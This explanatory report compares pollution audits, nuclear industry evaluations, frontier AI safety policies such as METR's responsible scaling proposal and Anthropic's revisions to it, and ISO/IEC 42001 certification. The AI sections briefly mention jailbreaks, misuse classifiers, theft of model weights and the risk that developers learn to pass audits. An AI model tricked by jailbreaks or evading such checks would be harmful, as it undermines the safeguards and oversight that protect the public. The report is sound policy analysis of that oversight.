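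Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board responded over 70% of the time with a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's power. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore receive an accurate report and still have little reason to clean up.

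### From the experiment to the rulebook

According to 3ie, which funded the study, the board agreed in 2012 to change its audit scheme, and the revised version is dated January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random across the state and that plants pay a fixed cost. In a later report, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India also states that the board assigns auditors every year.

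India's national government introduced environmental audit rules in 2025. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from projects where they have financial or professional ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

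Enforcement may be the harder problem. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. A former chairman of one board told the outlet that somebody still has to act on violations after an auditor reports them. Meanwhile, the auditors' role is growing. Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* describes changes under which registered private auditors can visit plants to verify compliance and plants' permits to operate no longer expire.

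### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the victims' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable.

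The subsidiary had reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, but its recommendations were largely ignored, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. The centre, a campaigning organisation, also says TÜV SÜD employees saw that the dam fell short of the required stability factor. It alleges they then switched to faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to certify the dam.

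Courts are still examining these allegations. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) reports that the trial of employees of TÜV SÜD and of Vale, the mining company, opened in February 2026. In Germany, Munich prosecutors said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or in early 2027. A Munich court held three days of hearings that month on a claim for damages and still had expert and witness evidence to hear. These proceedings had not yet established whether the prospect of more work from Vale influenced the declaration.

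The auditor's calculation shows why a case like this is more dangerous than a false reading at a dye works, though it can't establish anyone's motives. If nobody repeats the auditor's work, a false declaration may be discovered only when the dam fails. An auditor who thinks a collapse is unlikely will then give little weight to even an enormous penalty. The penalty is also limited to what the company can pay, however much harm the collapse does. The claimants in Munich are seeking 3.2 billion Brazilian reais from TÜV SÜD, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case moves forward* (2026).

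One remedy is for the government to do the audit. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine high-risk settings, from aircraft to medical software. Public bodies tended to take more control where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where checking was difficult and where the auditor would see sensitive information. The comparison does not measure whether public audits work better.

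### Evaluation by other nuclear companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, regulates American nuclear plants, but a private body that the industry pays for also evaluates them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and evaluate every plant. Each company had reason to care about the others' safety, because another serious accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to this shared danger, Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews and portrays INPO as a powerful force for change.

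INPO visits each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other nuclear companies, so the people watching a control-room crew may have run a similar control room. The team observes work, interviews staff and discusses its findings with the plant's managers. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

The public doesn't see the grade, but the company's chief executive does, and so do other chief executives at their annual meeting. A poor grade is therefore embarrassing in front of the people whose opinion a chief executive may value most. It can also cost the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

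The companies that INPO judges also fund it, just as plants in Gujarat paid their own auditors under the old system. But INPO's members pay dues into a common fund, and a company that dislikes its grade can't hire a more lenient institute, so *q* is close to zero for any one plant. The industry as a whole still has a conflict of interest, because the members together control INPO's budget and could weaken the institute if it were too strict with all of them.

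Unlike INPO, the NRC can close a plant, but it is debatable how real that threat was. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had shut down five operating plants in 25 years and had let others with similar problems keep running. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

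### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric, shows the limits of what INPO could do without the regulator. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. A year later they found the decline continuing. The company reorganised its nuclear management at the end of 1986 and made one vice president responsible solely for its two nuclear plants.

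On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on the job. On at least two occasions, three of the four control-room employees were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO had found the plant in decline 27 months before the shutdown, but its private criticism and any pressure from the grades and premiums had not been enough to fix the problems.

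The NRC's chairman blamed sloppy management and told the company's executives in September 1987 that the Peach Bottom plant would not reopen soon. INPO's president, Zack Pate, attributed the operators' behaviour to a major breakdown in management and, according to Three Mile Island Alert, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

Philadelphia Electric drew up a plan to restart the plant, and its chairman and chief executive, J. L. Everett, promised better self-assessment and independent checks that would reach the board. Early in 1988 Pate criticised the company's top management again, and within a few months its president had resigned and Everett had retired.

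INPO's criticism probably influenced the board of directors when the company changed its leadership, but the company was also paying for replacement power and needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant. The shutdown cost it about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times, including plant modifications and its share of a record $1.25 million fine. The fine was far smaller than the cost of keeping the plant closed. Ignoring INPO's advice about management had become much more expensive than it was in 1984.

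When the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989, 24 of its 39 control-room operators had worked there when it shut down. The company had retrained all of them and replaced some comfortable high-backed chairs.

### The case against secret grades

INPO's defenders argue that confidentiality makes its evaluations honest. Plant staff are more likely to admit mistakes to visiting colleagues if what they say won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and evaluators can write more bluntly. This is plausible, since a public grade would give every company a reason to hide problems from the evaluators and lobby for a better grade.

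But because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't compare its grades with what later happened at each plant, or tell whether it treats large members more gently than small ones. In a case that ended in 1992, a public-interest group sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Confidentiality also made it hard for people living near Peach Bottom in 1985 to press the company to act on INPO's criticism, even though they had more reason than anyone to want it to.

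There are compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An evaluator could keep interviews and technical details private but publish the grade, or be required to tell the regulator when a company ignores a serious finding. Either would reduce candour somewhat, but at Peach Bottom the extra pressure might have been worth it.

### Gujarat and INPO under the four tests

The Gujarat audits led the dirtiest plants to cut their water pollution, presumably at some expense, but most other plants changed little. Philadelphia Electric made its largest sacrifices only after the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

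Authority shifted in both places. In Gujarat, the regulator began choosing the auditors instead of the plants, a modest administrative change that removed the plants' main influence over what auditors wrote. Philadelphia Electric lost its two most senior executives, which is stronger evidence of change than its appointment of a new vice president before the shutdown.

There is less evidence on whether these arrangements keep working over time. Gujarat has kept assigning auditors, but Duflo and colleagues followed their reforms for only two years and warn that the engineers who repeat the readings could eventually start colluding with auditors. INPO has evaluated plants for more than four decades, but outsiders can't check whether a grade of 1 is as hard to earn as it used to be.

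The evidence of results is stronger for Gujarat, because the researchers measured pollution directly and could compare plants under the reform with similar plants under the old system. They also estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. For American nuclear plants, outsiders can count events such as emergency reactor shutdowns, which became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

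## METR and the spread of frontier safety policies

The auditors in Gujarat and INPO's evaluators checked plants against existing written limits and practices. In 2023 the companies building the most capable AI models had almost none. No law specified how dangerous a model could become before its developer had to add protection or stop. A small nonprofit suggested that developers write such rules for themselves in advance and publish them.

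METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It took its present name in December 2023, when it left ARC. METR came up with the responsible scaling policy (RSP), the first form of what people now call a frontier safety policy. The RSP is the best candidate in AI for a large change that an intermediary started.

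### What METR proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of what level of model capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when continuing would be too dangerous. A good policy would name the capabilities that set the limit, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. It would also commit the developer to pause if its protections fell behind, and let outsiders check that the developer was keeping its commitments.

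METR wanted the proposal to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a commitment to pause, and those who thought it was too early to worry could accept the commitment because the tests might never trigger it. Developers also gave up little by adopting it in 2023, when a pause still looked distant. The proposal therefore met both conditions for a product to spread, even though METR was not selling it for profit.

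METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped that RSPs would give companies and governments practice for later regulation. Some readers worried that METR would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, so a month after publication it edited the page to state more clearly that they are not.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. But in its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and thanked it for help testing whether models could act autonomously. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also mentions Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and emerging government proposals. METR credits Christiano with much of the content of its page and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing.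 In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR to develop and pitch the idea.

The outline of Anthropic's policy came mainly from METR, and Anthropic supplied much of the detail. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 fully, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

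### Threshold, test, safeguard, pause

Under such a policy, the developer first sets a capability threshold, for example for how much a model can help someone make biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic set a similar threshold at significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

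The developer then tests whether a model has crossed the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tried it on tasks involved in acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of laboratory questions. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a capable model will look harmless if they prompt it badly.

Crossing the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguards. Some stop users from getting dangerous help, for instance by training the model to refuse or by running classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

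The policy sets out what a developer must stop doing if the safeguards are missing. In METR's example, a developer that can't prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that can't prevent theft of the model's weights must secure them as well as it can and must not develop more models with that capability until its security improves. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model at the "High" level. At "Critical", its top level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

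The procedure assumes that a test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

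### From one company to twelve

The British government promoted the idea early. Before its AI summit in late 2023, it published 42 recommended practices and asked six leading companies to release their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the answers and found that only Anthropic had published a policy on scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

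OpenAI later published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2026.

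METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| How often, or when, to test | 9 |
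| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds, so they lack the first step of METR's proposed mechanism. This resembles the spread of TQM, when some companies were known for using the programme but practised little of it. Counting a policy's elements doesn't measure how well a company carries them out, and METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. The count also used Anthropic's policy as it stood before February 2026.

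Lawmakers then adopted part of the idea. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above what the model has reached. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

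The duty to comply means that a company that ignored its own framework would be breaking the law, not just embarrassing itself. However, the company still writes the framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the document it offers to regulators is separate from its best-known voluntary promises.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared AI laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that state bills which mirrored industry practice had passed, while the most demanding ones had failed. Karnofsky similarly concluded from his own policy discussions that officials care enormously about whether a practice would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do. He doesn't think any legislature has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

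As the legal deadlines approached in 2026, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

### What changed inside the companies

The most detailed account comes from Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025. He helped invent RSPs and led the rewrite of Anthropic's, so he has a stake in how they are seen, but he is frank about what went wrong.

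Karnofsky's main example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the RSP. Researchers worked on better classifiers largely because the policy required a defence. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Customers asked for exemptions, and partners selling Claude on other platforms had to run the same classifiers.

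Many of the people involved had other priorities. The policy gave them a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and a Responsible Scaling Officer met with different departments to keep them working towards it. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked that kind of backing. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether this particular goal deserved all the effort it received.

The results for security were mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff and tools and limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a large model's weights. But employees disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled colleagues with authorised access. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on the weights distracted the company from many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

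Documenting safeguards in writing had some effect in itself. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Less is public about other companies. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. Some developers have also introduced biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. According to METR's comparison, nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often the company will test its models, typically including before release.

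### Anthropic drops the pause

The promise to pause was central to how Anthropic first presented its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 reply to the British government, the company called the promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. One employee wrote an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

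The promise had always been conditional. In its 2023 proposal, METR suggested that a cautious developer might keep going if others were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed one if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was stricter than this.

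Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one made a weak case for other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. Third, some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

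Karnofsky adds a reason from inside Anthropic. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure. Auditors in Gujarat faced a cruder form of the same problem and reported most plants just under the limit.

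The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter Anthropic. But removing the penalty for crossing a threshold also removes a reason to stay below it. Risk assessments can then become more honest without making the developer any safer, much like the audits of Gujarat plants slightly over the limit. Anthropic could have kept a consequence and given the judgement to somebody outside the company who would lose nothing from a pause. Anthropic argued that there were no well-established organisations to do broad external reviews.

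Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that Anthropic might be following its rivals, and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the weakening of its policy. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were also negative at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and feared that the many companies that had copied its policy would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

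They came to a more favourable view by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly. But they also listed less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made and didn't, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of capability.

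### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security, designed to keep out state-backed thieves, became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

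Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, which he does faster when trying to beat his personal best than when trying for a world record. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether the roadmap will motivate staff as much as the threat of a pause did.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models in a Risk Report and explain why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund considered this a real advance, because a model can do harm before its release and no other leading developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

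The checks on these reports were weaker. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the published report and the model was "highly capable", which the policy defined very strictly. No Anthropic model met that definition in February 2026, though the company was already running trial reviews. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are right.

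On paper at least, the old policy specified in advance what would follow from a finding, as Bogen recommends. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report a high risk and still proceed if it explains its reasoning, how its safeguards compare with competitors', and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its decision depends partly on how little its own models add to the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

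Anthropic had issued four further versions by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Revising the policy this often can help the company apply lessons quickly, but outsiders will struggle to hold it to any particular wording.

### Have evaluators helped the companies more than they restrained them?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think the retreat was predictable. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities protect nobody unless a law forbids dangerous models, and that evaluators drew money and talented people away from campaigning for such a law. Meanwhile, developers could point to evaluators as evidence of responsibility.

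Some evaluators have acknowledged that testing is not enough. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, warned in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. It listed false confidence, safety-washing and developers learning to pass the audit among the dangers of its own work. It also said that tests of a model's behaviour can't guarantee that the model is safe.

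Apollo argues that tests can catch a dangerous model before it reaches the public, even if they miss some. Good tests can also show researchers during training that their method for making a model trustworthy has failed, so they can try again. Otherwise, the developer might find out only after an accident. A convincing demonstration, say of a model that hacks better than any human, could persuade officials to act. Outsiders may be blunter about such results than a developer's own staff, who might not want to hold up their colleagues.

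Both sides can claim support from the new laws. SB 53 and the EU Code require some of what evaluators had encouraged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their work only helped the companies. But if legislatures pass mainly what the industry already does, an intermediary that makes a modest practice normal may also limit how strict the law becomes. There is little evidence on whether a stricter law would have passed if evaluators had campaigned for one instead, so the claim that they prevented it remains a guess.

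The campaigners also think the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should have to show that their work won't kill people, whereas evaluation lets them continue until somebody finds a danger. The original RSPs partly answered this complaint by requiring a developer to have its protections ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic also added safeguards in 2025 when it could no longer show that the risk was low. Version 3.0 weakens that answer, because Anthropic now recommends its strictest standard, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone.

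Campaigners also doubt that evaluators are independent, because evaluators rely on developers for access and people move between the two. Karnofsky worked with METR to pitch RSPs, then joined Anthropic and led the removal of its pause commitment. This makes it hard to treat METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy as the work of two separate organisations that checked each other, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith. Few people understand frontier models well, and banks and their regulators exchange staff for similar reasons.

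### Would the policies have come without METR?

Some kind of safety policy would probably have appeared without METR. Before METR published its page, several companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for the ability to copy themselves. The British government asked for policies on scaling a month after Anthropic published its own, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on theirs. The first version of Anthropic's policy lists government proposals as an influence alongside ARC Evals.

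These influences are hard to separate from METR's. According to METR's page, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and a Californian state senator had already discussed responsible scaling. METR had also consulted several parties before it published, so the companies and governments that seem to have reached the idea independently may have heard about it from METR or from each other. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If so, METR may have influenced them through Anthropic, but Anthropic has reasons to describe itself as the leader.

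METR and its collaborators probably contributed a workable design when companies and governments wanted one. Without it, policies might have come later and varied more, perhaps as general statements of principle like those many companies had already published. Conditions for stopping would have been the easiest part to leave out. No comparison group exists to test this, because every leading developer heard about the idea at about the same time.

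### Frontier safety policies under the four tests

The filters in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, though the company described this burden as reasonable. Anthropic removed the policy's most expensive commitment, the pause, before it had to decide whether to honour it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the staff who built the classifiers are evidence that Anthropic, at least, shifted people and authority. A public goal seems to have given them influence over teams they didn't manage. It is less clear whether other developers did the same, since the Future of Life Institute has complained that some frameworks leave decision-making authority vague.

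The policies have lasted three years, and laws now require similar documents, so companies are unlikely to abandon them the way most large firms abandoned quality circles. The contents of the policies are more likely to change. Anthropic, for example, dropped the promise that could have become very costly to keep, though it kept the safeguards it had already built.

Improved resistance to jailbreaks is the best candidate for a measurable result, since outsiders can attack the filters and count how often the attacks succeed. But Karnofsky is the source of the claim that the policy caused the improvement, and stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons are only part of what RSPs were meant to achieve. Nobody has measured whether the policies have made a catastrophe less likely.

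## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an AI developer's management system

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two standards bodies in Geneva, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To be certified, a developer must meet requirements that an international committee wrote, and an outside auditor checks whether it does. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. By the summer of 2026, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertised certification, according to CEPA, a think tank that called the standard "AI's first global trust mark".

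### What a company must do

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it concerns how a company runs its AI work. The company first defines the scope of its management system, which is the set of products and activities the system will cover. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. Staff carry out a risk assessment and an assessment of how the AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

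Next, the company chooses its controls, the measures that deal with those risks. An annex to the standard offers 38 controls in nine groups, including data, the AI system's life cycle, and relations with suppliers and customers, according to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a vendor's guide. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, but the company records which ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.

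The company must also check its own work. Internal auditors look for gaps between the written procedures and what staff do, and senior managers review the whole system at planned intervals and order corrections.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer worried that its chatbot could help someone make a poison would record the risk, put somebody in charge of it, choose a response such as a filter, measure how well the filter works, and bring the results to the management review. But the standard doesn't specify how well the filter has to work. Two developers whose filters stop 99% and 60% of dangerous requests could both qualify for certification if each had followed its own procedure and met its own target.

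### From scope to surveillance

The choice of scope matters most because the auditor examines only what falls inside it. Oracle, for example, has separate certified management systems for its cloud AI services, its health services and its life sciences services. A developer could certify its management system for the chatbot it sells and leave out an experimental model that only its own engineers use. Starting that way would be sensible for a company with limited staff, but the audit would not cover the model that outsiders know least about.

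The audit has two stages, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a sales page by the certifier Sensiba. In stage 1, auditors check whether the management system described in the company's documents meets the standard. The company receives a report and has time to fix problems. In stage 2, auditors check whether staff have put the system and its controls into practice, usually by interviewing people and sampling records.

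The certifier issues the certificate once the company has dealt with any major failure to meet a requirement. Auditors return every year for a shorter surveillance audit, and after three years the company needs another full audit.

Stage 2 and the surveillance visits guard against decoupling. A company can't keep its certificate by writing a policy and then ignoring it, because an auditor will eventually ask for the minutes of the meeting at which managers discussed it. But the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the policy reduces any danger.

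Certifiers admit some of these limits in writing. EY CertifyPoint's *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS Master Certificate* (2026), issued to Google under the older quality standard ISO 9001, notes that certifiers look only at samples and therefore disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". The disclaimer is in the small print, and few customers who see the badge on a website will read it.

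### Who checks the certifier

Private certifiers, not ISO, do the audits. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers by reviewing their files and watching some of their auditors at work. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited. Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work under international agreements, so a customer in Germany can rely on a certificate from a firm in Florida.

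Certifiers follow a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to certify a management system they designed for a client. A second rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It came out in 2025, after Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had received their first certificates. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first certifier accredited under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme.

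In the Gujarat auditor's calculation, accreditation raises *d*, the chance that somebody catches a careless or dishonest auditor. It doesn't change *q*, the chance of losing a client after a harsh report, because the company still chooses and pays its certifier. The relationship can look cosy. When IBM announced the certificate for its Granite language models, the press release quoted Schellman's chief executive calling it "a major milestone" for the technology landscape as well as for IBM. A tax inspector would be unlikely to appear in a similar press release, though the quote isn't evidence that the audit was lenient.

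### Which developers hold the certificate

Google was one of the first large developers to announce a certificate, in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). Anthropic (2025) followed in January, and Microsoft (2025) had a certificate for its Copilot assistant by March. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists the standard among the company's accreditations but gives no date or certifier.

| Developer | Announced | Certifier | Scope |
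|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Not named in the announcement | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | "Our AI management system", with no list of products |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and its business chat |
| OpenAI | No date given | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models |

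Microsoft also has a certificate from Mastermind for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry. Cohere (2025), a Canadian developer, announced its own certificate in June 2025. A developer can cite the standard without being audited. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to it alongside American government guidance and industry practice.

OpenAI's scope is the broadest in the table because it includes models as well as products, but the company's pages don't quite match. *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products six other audit programmes cover but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to the *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not this one. The pages may differ because OpenAI updates them at different times, but a customer who wants to know exactly what an auditor examined would have to ask.

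Developers mostly want the certificate for their business customers. Anthropic lists it in a help article about its commercial products, next to its security credentials. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says customers can use Copilot's certificate when they seek their own, though they will still need an assessor for their part of the work. Each certificate can therefore create demand for others further down the supply chain, which benefits certifiers.

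### What happened at Anthropic four months later

Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low.

A customer could not have learned this from the certificate, which would have looked the same however much or little the model helped a novice. The auditors would have had reason to ask whether Anthropic assessed such risks and acted on the results, but not to repeat the biology tests, and the standard gave them no threshold to compare the results with. The certificate also didn't depend on the pause commitment that Anthropic removed in February 2026.

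The audit isn't at fault for any of this. Anthropic noticed a rising risk and responded, which is what a management system is for. But a developer with an equally well-organized system and worse tests might have missed the risk and could still have held the same certificate.

### Certified firms elsewhere

Older management-system standards have existed long enough for researchers to study their effects. The main difficulty is selection bias, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification.

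Suppose, for example, that certified factories have 7 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 11. Before any factory was certified, the first group already had fewer injuries, 10 compared with 12. Injuries therefore fell by 3 in the certified group and by 1 in the other. If the certified factories would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, certification prevented 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, half the 4 that the simple comparison suggests.

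To account for selection, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so its weak effect on injuries is unsurprising, but the result does suggest that a well-documented company isn't automatically safer.

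OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work, is a closer comparison. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, used injury records from American workplaces to separate selection from the effect of certification. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to become certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is the best evidence that a standard about processes can improve results, though a matched comparison can't exclude every other explanation. For example, a new manager might both seek certification and improve safety habits.

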